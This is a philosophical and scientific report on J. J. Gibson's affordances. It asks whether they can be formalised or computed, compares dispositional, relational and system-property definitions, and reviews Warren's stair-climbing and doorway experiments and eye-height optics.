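# Gibsonian Affordances and Whether They Can Be Computed

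## Gibson's idea of an affordance, and what formalising it could mean

An affordance is a possibility for action that an environment offers a particular animal, for good or ill. A low step affords climbing to an adult, a gap in a hedge affords passage to a fox, and the brink of a cliff affords falling to most walking animals. The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun from the verb "to afford". The concept belongs to ecological psychology, the school he founded, which starts the study of perception from the surroundings in which animals live and act. The word has since spread to design, robotics and artificial intelligence, often with a different meaning. *On the Evolution of a Radical Concept*, a review of its use by later experimental psychologists, finds that the concept "now deviates significantly from Gibson's original intention". To ask whether a computer could work out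 affordances, we therefore have to settle what Gibson meant and what we mean by "work out".

### Surfaces, seats and cubes

*The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of Gibson's 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*, begins with the ground. A surface affords an animal support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, extended enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight, so a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. A supporting surface that is also knee-high affords sitting, whether it is a ledge or a couch and whatever its colour. Knee height differs between a child and an adult, so the same bench may be a seat for one and not for the other. Similarly, an object is graspable if it has opposite surfaces closer together than the span of the hand, so a person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one.

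Gibson concluded from these cases that an affordance "cannot be measured as we measure in physics". His point concerns units. The height of a step in centimetres is the same for everyone, but whether someone can climb it also depends on the length of their leg. Dividing the step's height by the climber's leg length gives a body-scaled ratio, a measure of the environment over a measure of the body.

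Such a ratio is a physical quantity. Both lengths can be measured with the same tape, and physicists routinely make comparisons like this, as when they compare a log's density with that of water to tell whether the log will float. So the remark is weaker than it sounds. It rules out a scale of climbability that ignores the climber, but it doesn't rule out measurement itself.

Gibson took almost thirty years to reach this position. Costall (2012), in *Canonical affordances in context*, traces it back to a chapter on meaning in Gibson's first book, of 1950, where food "looks eatable" and shoes look wearable. The noun itself appears in 1966. Gibson, in *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems*, offered it as "a substitute for values" and explained that he meant "simply what things furnish, for good or ill". A paper of 1977, which Costall quotes, added that an affordance is neither a subjective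 quality nor an objective property, if "objective" means having no reference to any animal. It is a combination of physical properties suited to a given animal's way of feeding, acting or moving. (Whether that makes it a disposition of the object, a relation or something else is a dispute that Gibson left to his successors.)

Between his 1966 and 1979 books, Gibson reversed the order in which he thought people perceive an object's qualities and its affordances. In 1966, an observer perceives an object's constant properties, such as its size, shape and texture, and "can go on to detect" what it affords. In 1979, people ordinarily notice what a thing affords and pick out its separate qualities only when an experimenter asks them to, and an infant begins with the affordance. Gibson appealed to "much evidence" about infants but cited none at that point in the chapter. A programmer building a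 perceiving machine would naturally choose the 1966 order, measuring the features and then deriving the use, but the later Gibson rejected that order as an account of perception.

Gibson also used affordances to restate the ecologists' idea of a niche, which describes how a species lives more than where it lives. He proposed that a niche is a set of affordances, and that a kind of animal and a kind of niche imply each other. Animals depend on the environment to live, but the environment existed before them, so Gibson did not treat the niche as a private world inside the animal's head. He added that the environment may offer affordances that no species has yet used.

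### The optic array and direct perception

Affordances are useful to an animal only if it can detect them. For Gibson the central question was therefore "whether information is available in ambient light for perceiving them". Classical theories of vision make that look unlikely. They start with rays of light striking receptors, and a single ray is the same whether its source is near or far. On this view, the perceiver has to supply the missing meaning from memory or by inference.

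Gibson began with the ambient optic array, which is the light arriving at a point of observation from all directions, structured by the surrounding surfaces. His unpublished memo *On the Concept of the “Visual Angle” in an Optic Array* (1972) describes the array as a set of solid angles, which can be pictured as cones of irregular cross-section whose tips meet at the point of observation. The sky fills one angle and the earth fills the complementary one, and the skyline is the contrast between them. The earth's angle contains the smaller angles of houses and trees, which contain those of bricks and leaves, and the subdivision has no lowest level. The array exists at a place whether or not an eye is there to sample it.

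When an observer moves, nearly all of these angles change. If a walker cuts the distance to a postbox to a third, the angle it fills grows about threefold. Gibson used the term "invariants" for patterns in stimulation that stay the same while other aspects of it change. In a chapter of *Approaches to Cognition*, William Mace gives the example of the sky, which remains lighter and less textured than the ground after nightfall and over a long walk. Gibson sorted invariants by the type of change during which they stay constant: a change of illumination, a change of the point of observation, a turn of the head that samples another part of the same array, or a local event such as a ball rolling past.

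Change can be informative too. In 1969, as Mace recounts, George Kaplan filmed a sheet of white paper covered with random blobs of ink. For each new frame he cut a thin column out of the last one, slid one side over to close the gap, and filled the space left by the shift with fresh blobs. No single frame contained a visible edge, but when the film ran, viewers saw one surface pass behind another where texture was disappearing, and they saw the hidden surface as still there. Ecological psychologists use the word specification for a lawful link between a pattern in stimulation and a fact of the environment, which makes detecting the pattern enough to perceive the fact. Kaplan's film had no surfaces at different depths, so it shows only what viewers respond to. The evidence that the link is lawful has to come from the optics of opaque surfaces, which do hide one another in this way.

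If light specifies its sources, an animal can perceive directly, by detecting the specifying information, without inference from meaningless sensations. Mace describes the classical perceiver as taking two steps, detecting something meaningless and then interpreting it, whereas Gibson's perceiver takes one, detecting structure that already belongs to a particular layout of surfaces. Both accounts allow the underlying bodily and neural machinery to be arbitrarily complicated.

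Gibson himself raised an objection to extending his account from surfaces to affordances. A sceptic may grant that light contains information about slope and texture but deny that it contains any about whether something is good to eat. Gibson replied that a unique combination of invariants "is just another invariant". If light specifies that a surface is level, flat, extended and rigid, it also specifies the combination of these properties, which is what affords support. The optic array at the point an observer occupies also includes the observer's own nose, hands and legs, so it contains information about the body as well as the world. Gibson's reply answers the worry that affordances are too complex to perceive, but it does not establish that any given affordance has an invariant of its own. Gibson also conceded that animals often misperceive the food value of substances.

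The gap has to be closed case by case, and in 1981 Turvey, Shaw and colleagues set out a method with two stages. The first, a kind of physics, is to find the properties of the environment that accompany the affordance by more than accident. The second, mathematical optics, is to look for an optical variable that corresponds strictly to those properties. Critics have doubted from the start that perception can do without inference, even when such a variable exists.

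### The postbox

Before Gibson, the Gestalt psychologists had stressed that things look useful. Their school began in Germany and held that people perceive organised wholes rather than sums of sensations. Kurt Koffka, one of the psychologists Gibson said he owed most to, wrote in 1935 that a postbox "invites" the mailing of a letter and that a handle "wants to be grasped". He called this quality demand character. Kurt Lewin had coined a similar German term, *Aufforderungscharakter*, which one translator rendered as "invitation character" and another as "valence". Lewin drew valences with arrows to show a person being pushed towards an object or away from it.

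Both placed such qualities in the object as experienced rather than in the physical object, because physics does not describe objects as inviting action. They also made these qualities depend on the observer's needs. Koffka's postbox has its demand character only for somebody with a letter to post, and loses it once the letter is posted.

Gibson disagreed. He held that there is only one postbox, the real one, and that it affords mailing to anyone who writes letters and lives in "a community with a postal system", whether or not that person has a letter in hand. Needing to mail a letter may direct attention to the affordance but does not create it, and mailing the letter does not remove it. A valence could therefore be written as a function of the object, the person and the person's present need, and an affordance as a function of the object and the person alone. This makes affordances easier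 to compute, because a program could judge whether a step is climbable without knowing whether anyone wants to go upstairs.

The postbox example also raises a difficulty. A flat surface at knee height affords sitting because of its shape and stiffness and the length of a leg, but whether letters dropped in a postbox will reach their addresses cannot be determined by measuring the box and a hand, because it depends on the postal system. Critics of direct perception often used the postbox to argue that someone unfamiliar with postboxes could stare at one in isolation and never find out what it is for. Costall thinks they were right. He separates affordances in general from "canonical affordances", the conventional uses that artefacts have within a community. A chair, for example, is for sitting on even while someone is standing on it to change a light bulb. Costall complains that Gibson's insistence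 that the natural and cultural environments are one world led him to treat the two kinds of use alike. This seems fair, because Gibson's description of the postbox mentions the community, but his account of the optic array includes nothing that would specify a community.

### Mistakes, and names for things

Affordances exist whether or not anyone notices them, so people and animals can be wrong about them. Gibson's two main examples both involve glass. In 1960 Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk built the visual cliff, a sheet of plate glass extending over the edge of a drop. The glass would have held a crawling infant safely, but many infants patted it and still would not crawl onto it, because the light reaching their eyes was what a drop would produce. An adult who walks into a closed glass door makes the opposite mistake. As he approaches, the doorway expands in his optic array as an empty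 opening would, and he steers correctly by what he sees until he hits the glass. James Gibson remarked that a little dirt on the glass would have prevented the collision.

The safe cliff looked dangerous and the unsafe door looked safe because, on Gibson's account, the array in both cases specified air where there was glass. This is hard to reconcile with a strict notion of specification. If clean glass and empty air can produce the same array, then that array is not lawfully tied to air alone, and at most the link holds where invisible barriers are rare. In 1966 Gibson had allowed for two kinds of failure, one where the available information is inadequate and one where the observer does not pick up adequate information. He counted only the second as the observer's fault. In either case, a judgement can be checked against the facts, and a computed answer about an affordance can be right or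 wrong in the same sense as a perceived one.

Gibson also denied that we see what a thing affords by recognising what kind of thing it is. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or the bob of a pendulum. These uses do not exclude one another, and their names play no part in perceiving them. He cited the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had argued that things with the same name often have no defining set of features in common, only a family resemblance. *The affordance hypothesis*, a recent preprint, treats this denial as central, presenting affordances as the rival to the view that meaningful perception involves classification. It also identifies two problems that remain open: how to study affordances without falling back on categories, and how to explain the fact that humans do classify things.

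Gibson's objection to categories is best read as aimed at fixed kinds of object with uses attached to them, not at every yes-or-no question about an action. A program that recognises a staircase and then looks up "climb" under "staircase" works in the way Gibson rejected. A program that compares the height of a step with the length of a leg doesn't need a name for the step. It still sorts steps into climbable and not climbable, but so does a volunteer who answers yes or no in an experiment.

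### Four things that "formalising" can mean

In this report, an algorithm is a procedure that a Turing machine could carry out. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and it reads and writes symbols one at a time according to fixed rules. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be used in its absence. For example, the memory of a staircase lets a person at the office plan how to get a sofa up to the flat.

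People who ask whether affordances can be formalised may mean any of four things. A stair can show how the four differ. Gibson wrote that steps afford stepping "relative to the size of the person's legs".

Describing an affordance means stating mathematically what must hold for it to exist. For example, a step of height R could be described as climbable by a person with legs of length L if and only if R/L ≤ c, where c is a constant determined by experiment. A better description would add the climber's strength and flexibility, and a complete one would also state which pattern in the light specifies the ratio. Gibson did not object to this project. He told experimenters that they need not attach numbers to an invariant, only give it "an exact mathematical description" so that others could present it to their own observers. But he denied that perceivers do the mathematics. In *The Meaningful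 Environment*, an earlier chapter of the 1979 book, he observed that a child simply sees how far she is from a brink, even though the concept of a limit is a great intellectual achievement.

Decision is the task of computing whether a given action is afforded. Given R, L and c, this takes one division and one comparison. It is much harder if the input is a camera image, because the program must then recover the step's height from the picture and also needs information about the climber's body. Some well-defined properties have no decision procedure at all. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Nothing suggests that the climbability of stairs is undecidable, but we cannot assume that every affordance is decidable. Nor would a program that decides correctly show that animals decide in the same way, just as computing a planet's orbit does not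 show that the planet computes it.

In the learning sense, a system learns the decision procedure from experience instead of getting it from a programmer. A legged robot might try a hundred steps of different heights, record which it mounted and which made it fall, and settle on a value for c. It might also learn to sort steps correctly without ever representing c as a number. Either way, what it learns is limited by its trials, so a robot that has only walked on dry concrete has no data on which icy steps it can mount.

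Enumeration is the most demanding task, since it requires listing every possible use in advance. People climb stairs, but they also sit on them, stand flowerpots on them, hide things underneath them, and race toy cars down them. A program with decision procedures for twenty actions can run all twenty and print the ones that a stair affords, but that list is complete only with respect to those twenty actions. Gibson seems never to have expected a complete list. After a page of examples of what objects afford, Gibson wrote that "the list of examples could go on without end". Some later writers have argued from this open-endedness that no algorithm can compute affordances. Even if they are right about enumeration, they could still be wrong about decision, since a program may correctly judge whether a person can climb a stair without being able to list the stair's other uses.

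A system can compute affordances without having any of its own. An architect's program might take a tenant's leg length and report which staircases in a building the tenant can climb. Those affordances are the tenant's, because the program can't climb stairs. A walking robot is a less clear case, because the length of its legs does limit which steps it can climb. But Gibson wrote about animals, and he wanted to tie the terms "benefit" and "injury" to biological and behavioural facts such as nutrition, poisoning and falling off a cliff. The robot has affordances of its own if only the fit between body and surface matters, but someone who gives weight to Gibson's phrase "for good or ill" will first want to know what could be good or bad for a robot. People who disagree about this can still agree on whether the robot has correctly computed which steps it can climb.

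## Whether an affordance is a disposition, a system property or a relation

Gibson's successors have defined affordances in three main ways. In 1992 Michael Turvey defined an affordance as a disposition of the environment, like the solubility of salt. Stoffregen (2003), in *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System*, made it a property of the animal and the environment taken together, and in the same year Anthony Chemero made it a relation between the two. Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007), in *To afford or not to afford*, compared these definitions in search of a basis for a robot's control system and concluded that none could serve as one. Each definition still commits a modeller to certain variables, which can be illustrated with a staircase whose steps are 20 cm high and a woman whose legs are 80 cm long.

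### Three formulas for a staircase

A disposition is a property that a thing can have without showing it. Salt is soluble even while it is in the packet. *Affordances, Part 1* (2010), a blog post by a psychologist who had come to accept Turvey's view, lists Turvey's three marks of a disposition. It exists before anything actualises it. It is paired with another property, as salt's solubility is paired with water's power to dissolve. When the two meet in suitable circumstances, the result always follows. The climbability of the stairs is paired in this way with the woman's ability to climb. Turvey called the animal's half of such a pair its effectivity. The term goes back at least to Shaw, Turvey and Mace (1982), in *Ecological Psychology*, who tied it to what an animal's tissues and organs can do with reference to an environment.

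Turvey's formula is Wpq = j(Xp, Zq). X is the staircase and p is its climbability. Z is the woman and q is her ability to climb. The function j, for "juxtaposition", joins the two into a system W, a person climbing stairs. Then p is an affordance of X, and q the effectivity of Z, if and only if there is a third property r, here the climbing itself, that meets three conditions:

- W has r.
- W has neither p nor q.
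- Neither X nor Z has r alone.

The condition that W must lack p and q fits salt, because dissolving breaks up the electrical bonds that made the salt soluble, but it is hard to apply to climbing stairs. The staircase is still climbable while the woman is on it, and her legs are as long as before. The blogger admits to not understanding how the condition applies to action. Perhaps Turvey meant only that a whole can lack the properties of its parts, as the woman and staircase together cannot be climbed, but his salt example suggests something stronger.

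Stoffregen dropped both j and the puzzling condition. In his version, which Şahin and colleagues reproduce, Wpq is (Xp, Zq), and p and q can be ordinary properties such as step height and leg length. The relation between them, written p/q, defines a higher-order property h, which is an affordance if and only if the system has it and neither the staircase nor the woman has it alone. The slash can stand for any relation, but with stairs it is naturally division, so h is 20/80, or 0.25.

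Chemero wrote an affordance as Affords-φ(feature, ability), where φ is the behaviour. For the staircase this becomes Affords-climbing(step height, the woman's ability to climb). By an ability he meant a functional capacity shaped by evolution or the individual's development, which is more than a body measurement. A second woman with 80 cm legs who cannot lift them has the same ratio of step height to leg length but lacks the ability. Unlike Stoffregen, Chemero also included the behaviour in the formula. This is an advantage because step height and leg length matter for climbing, sitting and tripping, and one cannot tell from the ratio of 0.25 which of these the stairs afford.

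Chemero's formula also has weaknesses. If "ability to climb" just means being able to get up steps like these, the formula is circular. A modeller can avoid this by establishing the ability independently, for instance from the woman's strength and flexibility or her performance on other steps. Harmful affordances are harder to accommodate, because steep stairs afford falling and falling requires no ability.

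### An empty stairwell, a stumble and a lifeless planet

Suppose the woman is at home and the building is empty. On Turvey's definition the stairs remain climbable, because a disposition doesn't have to be in use. Chemero's relation also holds, much as one sister remains taller than another when they live in different cities. Stoffregen's answer depends on what counts as a system. If any person and any staircase make up a system, then h is still 0.25. If the parts have to be interacting, the affordance disappears whenever she leaves, and she could never take it into account when planning her route. The looser reading is therefore better, and it suits a formula without a joining function.

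Suppose a woman who climbed a staircase yesterday trips on its third step today. Turvey held that dispositions "never fail to be actualized when conjoined with suitable circumstances", so he would have to reply that the circumstances were unsuitable, perhaps because the step was wet. But unless we can list the suitable circumstances beforehand, this reply excuses any failure. Stoffregen objected that Turvey's account is wrong even when nobody trips, because affordances are "what one can do, not what one must do". A person at the foot of a staircase can walk away, whereas a crystal cannot help refracting light.

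Scarantino's *Affordances Explained* (2003) kept the view that affordances are dispositions but made it less strict. On his definition, an object affords something to an organism if, under normal background conditions, certain triggering circumstances would, with a certain probability, bring about a manifestation involving both of them. For our woman, the background conditions might be dry, well-lit stairs, and the manifestation might be her arrival at the landing. The trigger might be her trying to climb, in which case the stairs can afford climbing without making her climb. If the probability is 0.999, we should expect about one fall in a thousand attempts.

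The philosopher Barbara Vetter, in *Perceiving Potentiality*, considers even this too demanding. A toy of the right size affords grasping to an infant, although most of the infant's attempts will fail, so it is false that the infant would grasp it if she tried. Scarantino could assign the toy a low probability, but according to Vetter, he was inclined to reserve affordances for reliable cases. Vetter instead treats dispositions as "potentialities", possibilities that come in degrees. A champagne glass and a rock can both break, but the glass breaks much more easily, and no sharp line separates fragile things from the rest. The stairs afford climbing to the woman because she can climb them, given the laws of nature and what she and the stairs are actually like, and one stumble is not evidence that she can't.

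Vetter's account may count too many things as affordances. Someone who scrambles up a sheer wall once in ten thousand attempts has shown that climbing it is possible. Vetter allows that only potentialities above some minimum degree may count as affordances, but she doesn't say what the minimum is, so a model with a yes-or-no output must get its threshold from somewhere else. A model could instead output a probability. Koutamanis (2025), in *The Case for Design Affordances*, follows earlier experimental work in treating an affordance as a continuous function that gives an individual's likelihood of success.

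The stumble is less of a problem for the other two definitions, because the ratio stays at 0.25 throughout the fall and people who have an ability sometimes fail when they exercise it. But neither definition specifies how often the woman may fall before we should stop saying she is able to climb.

The hardest case is a rock ledge, also 20 cm high, on the Earth before there was any life. Stoffregen's definition gives no affordance here because there is no animal to complete the system, and Chemero's gives none because nothing can fill the ability term in his formula. Turvey's definition puts affordances in the environment, but on Vetter's reading it also gives the ledge none. Vetter takes Turvey to hold that a disposition can exist before its first use, but only if something has its partner, so that nothing would be water-soluble in a world without water.

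Some ecological psychologists find this unacceptable. Edward Reed argued in 1996 that affordances are resources that guide natural selection, which means that at least some must exist before the animals that evolve to use them. In 2003 Claire Michaels gave a qualified defence of "generic affordances" on similar grounds. On this view, a berry might be edible for animals with a certain digestive system before any such animal existed, and its edibility might favour the evolution of that system. A defender of the relational view can reply that the berry's sugars are enough to favour the system's evolution, and that edibility begins with the first animal able to digest the berry. Both descriptions seem to fit the same evolutionary history.

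Manuel Heras-Escribano defended the dispositional view in his 2019 book *The Philosophy of Affordances*. *In the Pursuit of an Ecological and Enactive Theory of Affordances*, a review by Sepúlveda-Pedro (2021), explains that Heras-Escribano rejects the "Aristotelian" position that a disposition is unreal until the conditions for showing it are in place. Gold, for instance, was malleable even before anyone made jewellery. He also rejects the "Platonic" position that a disposition can be real even if those conditions never arise, because he thinks a natural science shouldn't posit things that exist only in the abstract.

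His solution comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who called statements about dispositions "inference-tickets". On Ryle's view, calling a glass brittle licenses the inference that it will break if someone drops it, without reporting an additional fact about the glass. Similarly, calling the ledge climbable licenses the inference that an animal with long enough legs could get up it. We can make that inference about the lifeless Earth as well as the present one. But some of these inferences are good and others are bad, and the difference surely lies in facts about the ledge, such as its height and firmness. Ryle's idea explains how scientists can talk about affordances without settling what makes such talk true.

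### Whether the perceiver has to be part of the affordance

The definitions also have to fit with direct perception, and Stoffregen argued that Turvey's does not. If climbability belongs to the stairs alone, the woman who perceives it learns nothing about herself. She would then have to infer that she can climb them by combining what she sees with knowledge of her own legs, and Gibson's theory was supposed to make that kind of inference unnecessary. Chemero similarly argued that if she and her neighbour perceive the same property of the stairs, nothing in what they perceive distinguishes her perception from his.

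Supporters of Turvey answer that perception needs something that can structure light. *Affordances, Part 1* counts this in favour of his definition, because a property of the environment can structure light. Stairs reflect light, while a ratio does not. But the optic array also includes the observer's own body, so a pattern in the light could depend on the stairs and the body together. The argument therefore doesn't favour either definition.

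Vetter believes that the parties are describing parts of a single package. In her example, a key has an intrinsic potentiality to open locks of a certain shape, whether or not any such lock exists. The key and a particular door also have a joint potentiality for the key to open the door. The key therefore has the power to open that door, and it loses this power if somebody changes the lock, although the key itself stays the same. Other powers depend on there being suitable partners, but not on any particular one. Bill Clinton, for example, is recognisable as long as there are people who can recognise him.

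On this scheme, Stoffregen and Chemero identify affordances with joint potentialities. Scarantino's definition names a particular organism, so the affordances it describes resemble the key's power over one door. Turvey's resemble Clinton's recognisability. Generic affordances are intrinsic potentialities. Since all of these exist whenever a suitable animal is present, Vetter thinks that which one to call an "affordance" is a merely verbal question.

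The simple rule for stairs, R/L ≤ c, supports her, because all four notions of an affordance can be derived from it. If R is 20 cm, the rule holds for the set of leg lengths of at least 20/c cm. This set corresponds to the generic affordance and depends only on the stairs. If anyone's leg length is in the set, the stairs are climbable in Turvey's sense. If this woman's leg length of 80 cm is in it, the stairs are climbable for her in Scarantino's sense, and the pair (20, 80) satisfies the relation that Stoffregen and Chemero have in mind.

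But the choice matters to a modeller, who would have to answer a different question, with different inputs, under each of the four accounts. A staircase built for giants would be climbable in Turvey's sense if a single giant existed, even though the woman could not climb it.

Şahin and colleagues think much of the dispute arises because most authors, including Gibson, switch between three perspectives without saying so. They imagine a robot dog playing with a ball while a person the dog cannot see looks on. We can describe the affordance from the perspective of the dog, the environment or the onlooker. The onlooker will naturally locate the affordance in the dog and ball together, but the dog's controller may only need to register something about the ball.

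### Invitations and the landscape of affordances

On any of these definitions, the woman is surrounded by far more affordances than she ever acts on. In *Affordances can invite behavior*, Withagen, de Poel and colleagues (2012) argued that some affordances invite an animal to act as well as making the action possible. In their view, whether an affordance is inviting depends on several dimensions of the relationship between the animal and its environment. The same staircase may attract a child who likes jumping and put off her father, who is carrying the shopping, although both can climb it.

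In a conversation, the philosopher Susanna Siegel distinguished between seeing that a lock of hair over someone's eye could be moved aside and also feeling prompted to move it. In these terms, Koffka's remark about the postbox described an invitation, and Gibson's reply described an affordance. Vetter leaves invitation out of her account of affordances because many affordances don't prompt anyone to act.

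Enactivists, who understand the mind through the self-maintaining activity of living things, start with how affordances invite action. Maiese (2021), in *Enactivism, the Field of Affordances, and Mental Disorder*, describes their approach as turning attention to agency, lived experience and what makes an affordance solicit action. Sepúlveda–Pedro uses the approach to criticise Heras-Escribano, arguing that a dispositional account fits a well-designed robot as easily as an animal, whereas an apple matters to an animal because its body needs what the apple contains. This is a good reason to include bodily needs in a model of which affordances invite action. It is a less persuasive objection to a model of climbability, because hunger does not directly affect whether a step is too high.

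Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein extended Chemero's relational account in 2014 to cover skills and social practices. They replaced an individual's ability with the abilities available in a "form of life", Wittgenstein's term for a community's shared ways of living. The "landscape of affordances" is everything the surroundings offer to people who share a form of life. A person's "field" of affordances is the much smaller part that stands out to her in a particular situation. On this account, stairs are part of the human landscape even for someone who cannot climb them.

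The extension allows for affordances that depend on custom. Koutamanis mentions the habit of walking on the right side of a staircase, and a roped-off museum chair that visitors may not sit on. The chair's height and the visitor's legs are suitable for sitting, but a rule forbids it, and someone who has never been in a museum might not know the rule. A model that includes such cases has to specify a community and include facts about its customs, because people elsewhere may keep to the left.

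### What a formal model has to contain

The table sets out what each definition requires in the case of the staircase.

| Definition | What the model must contain | Can it leave out the animal? |
|---|---|---|
| Turvey: disposition with an existing partner | Properties of the stairs, a matching effectivity, and the climbing that results | It can leave out any particular person, but somebody able to climb must exist |
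| Scarantino: disposition relative to one organism | The stairs, a named person, background conditions, a trigger, an outcome and its probability | No |
| Vetter: joint potentiality | The stairs, the person, the action, and how easily it is possible | No |
| Stoffregen: system property | A property of the stairs, a property of the person, and a relation between them | No |
| Chemero: relation | A behaviour, a feature of the stairs, and an ability | No |
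| Reed and Michaels: generic affordance | Properties of the stairs, and a description of the bodies that could climb them | No such animal has to exist, but the model must describe one |
| Withagen and colleagues: invitation | An affordance, and whatever makes it attractive to this animal now | No |
| Rietveld and Kiverstein: landscape | Aspects of the surroundings, and the abilities and practices of a community | It can leave out the individual from the landscape, but not from the field |

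A model of how animals perceive affordances needs further variables for the visible signs of an affordance, which can differ from the properties that produce it. Vetter points out that we can see that an apple is edible without seeing the nutrients that make it so, and that milk looks nourishing although nobody sees lactose. The apple's colour and shape only indicate that it is edible. This distinction is easy to overlook with stairs, because the height that makes them climbable is also visible. A program that judges food from photographs has only the indicators, so a wax apple could fool it.

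Every definition in the table mentions an animal's body or abilities, but in practice writers often leave these out. Koutamanis complains that several recent publications on affordances omit effectivities or replace them with vaguer terms such as "characteristics of the user". He gives the example of people who learned to type on their phones with their thumbs, which changed their effectivities to match what the device offered.

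An engineer who builds software for a single walking robot might write the rule "climb if the step is under 18 cm". The rule has no variable for the robot, but the 18 cm limit depends on the robot's body. If somebody straps a heavy load to its back, the rule may become false even though the steps haven't changed.

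## How the limits of action are measured and how light specifies them

A limit of 18 cm holds for one robot with one load. The psychologist William Warren wanted a limit that would hold for people of any size, so he divided the height of a step by the climber's leg length. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, his 1984 study was the first published experiment specifically on affordances, and thousands have followed. Many of them measure an action boundary, the value of such a ratio at which an action stops being possible.

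### Steps and legs

Warren compared short men, who averaged about 164 cm, with tall men, who averaged about 190 cm. The men looked at steps of different heights and judged which ones they could climb without using their hands or knees. The critical step height was the one they judged climbable half the time. Warren calculated leg length by subtracting each man's sitting height from his standing height, according to *Climbability*, a page from the University of Oklahoma's health sciences centre.

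The tall men judged higher steps climbable than the short men did. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* recounts that this difference disappeared when Warren divided the critical height by leg length. Both groups set the limit at about 0.88 of leg length. By this rule, someone with a 90 cm leg can climb a step of up to about 79 cm, and someone with a 75 cm leg can climb one of up to about 66 cm. Only the first person could climb a 70 cm step, which is roughly the height of a desk.

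Warren's model of the body gives the same figure. In the model, Rc = L + U − K, where Rc is the critical step height and L, U and K are the lengths of the whole leg, the upper leg and the lower leg. When a climber stands on one straight leg, her hip is at height L. If she lifts her other thigh until it points straight up, that knee is at L + U and her foot hangs K below it. For a 90 cm leg with an upper part of 39.6 cm and a lower part, including the foot, of 50.4 cm, the formula gives 79.2 cm, which is 0.88 of the leg's length.

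Warren computed the climbing ability in this comparison from the model. *Perception of Affordance during Short-Term Exposure to Weightlessness in Parabolic Flight*, a later experiment on doorways, describes his participants' judgements as agreeing with computed capabilities. So the result shows that young men's judgements match the geometry of a flexible leg, which leaves out strength. This matters for older people. Seifert, Araújo and Davids (2024), in *Understanding Skilled Adaptive Behavior*, cite work from 1992 in which Jürgen Konczak and colleagues found that flexibility and strength account for judgements of step height better than leg length does.

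Later results with children are also less consistent. When tall and short boys and men judged steps in projected images, the tall participants did not accept higher steps than the short participants did. In a second experiment, twelve-year-old boys tended to overestimate what they could climb, and practice reduced the error.

Warren also measured men's oxygen use on a motor-driven staircase with adjustable steps, and found that climbing a given height took the least energy when each step was about 0.26 of leg length. When he asked people which stairs looked most comfortable, their choices centred on 0.25. A staircase with 20 cm steps is therefore close to ideal for the woman with 80 cm legs. This optimum is separate from the boundary, and a program given only the boundary would accept 70 cm steps for her.

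An accurate sense of one's limit doesn't guarantee accurate stepping. Skervin, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Using a stair horizontal-vertical illusion to increase foot clearance*, studied staircases in which one step is taller than the rest. People fail to notice the difference, so their feet pass closer to the edge of that step. The test staircase had seven steps, with the fifth only 1 cm higher than the others. The researchers proposed adding a visual pattern that makes people misperceive a step as taller than it is, so that they lift their feet higher.

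### Doorways and shoulders

In 1987 Warren and Suzanne Whang applied the same method to gaps. *Information Is Where You Find It* (Warren, 2021) describes their three experiments. In the first, small and large adults walked through openings of different widths. As the openings got narrower, the large adults began to turn their shoulders at wider openings than the small adults did. When the researchers divided the width of the opening by shoulder width, the two sets of data coincided. Both groups began to turn at a ratio of 1.3, which is an opening of 52 cm for shoulders 40 cm wide.

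A rigid 40 cm board would fit through a 41 cm gap. People need more room because their bodies sway as they walk, and Warren reports that the extra margin correlates with the amount of sway. Still, 1.3 is the ratio of gap width to shoulder width at which people choose to turn when walking naturally. Someone who took care could walk straight through a somewhat narrower gap, so this boundary describes comfortable behaviour more than what is possible.

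In the second experiment, people judged whether they could walk through a gap without turning their shoulders. Some stood still 5 m away and looked with one eye through a screen that restricted their view. Others used both eyes while walking from 7 m to 5 m away. In both conditions, small and large people judged a gap passable if it was at least 1.16 times their shoulder width. For someone with 40 cm shoulders, that is about 46 cm, so she might judge a 49 cm gap passable and then turn her shoulders while walking through it. Warren suggests that the slight difference in instructions may explain this mismatch between judgment and action.

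### Measuring by the horizon

The people behind the screen looked with one motionless eye, so they could not use binocular vision or movement, yet they judged the gaps as well as the walkers did. The light must therefore have carried some information about the size of the gap relative to the body. Warren and Whang proposed that this information came from the horizon ratio, which the vision scientist Harold Sedgwick had worked out in the 1970s.

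When someone stands on flat ground with her eyes at height E, her line of sight to the horizon runs parallel to the ground. It therefore crosses any upright object taller than E at that height, however far away the object is. If the horizon cuts a tree halfway up, the tree is twice her eye height. If the horizon passes just above a fence, the fence is slightly lower than her eyes.

The general formula takes two angles. Let α be the angle from the horizon down to the base of the object, and γ the angle from the horizon up to its top. If the object has height H and stands at distance d, then tan α = E/d and tan γ = (H − E)/d. Adding the two gives H/d, and dividing by tan α removes the distance:

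H/E = (tan α + tan γ) / tan α

When the horizon cuts the object in half, the two tangents are equal and H/E is 2. The width G of a gap can be found in the same way. If β is half the gap's horizontal visual angle, then tan β = G/(2d), and so G/E = 2 tan β / tan α. Both formulas give size in eye heights without requiring the observer to know the distance.

Shoulder width is about a quarter of standing eye height, so a boundary at 1.16 shoulder widths is also a boundary at 0.29 eye heights. Someone who has learned that figure could judge a gap from the two angles alone.

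The third experiment tested this by raising the floor behind the screen without telling the observers. Suppose a woman's eyes are 160 cm above the floor she stands on, and the floor she sees beyond the screen is 20 cm higher. The base of the gap then appears at the angle it would have if her eyes were 140 cm above the floor. If she relies on the ratio of 0.29, her limit should drop from about 46 cm to about 41 cm. Warren and Whang's observers accepted narrower gaps when the floor was higher. Their boundary was at 0.29 of the effective eye height, compared with 0.28 with the normal floor.

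This is good evidence that people use eye height to judge width, because the researchers changed the optical variable while the gap and the observer's body stayed the same. It leaves open whether using such a variable counts as inference, since someone who calculated the width from the same angles would make the same mistake. In the experiment on weightlessness, people in free fall aboard an aircraft adjusted a virtual doorway until it looked just wide enough. As before, they accepted narrower doorways when the virtual floor was raised. They also accepted narrower doorways in weightlessness than on the ground, so the apparent floor was not the only influence.

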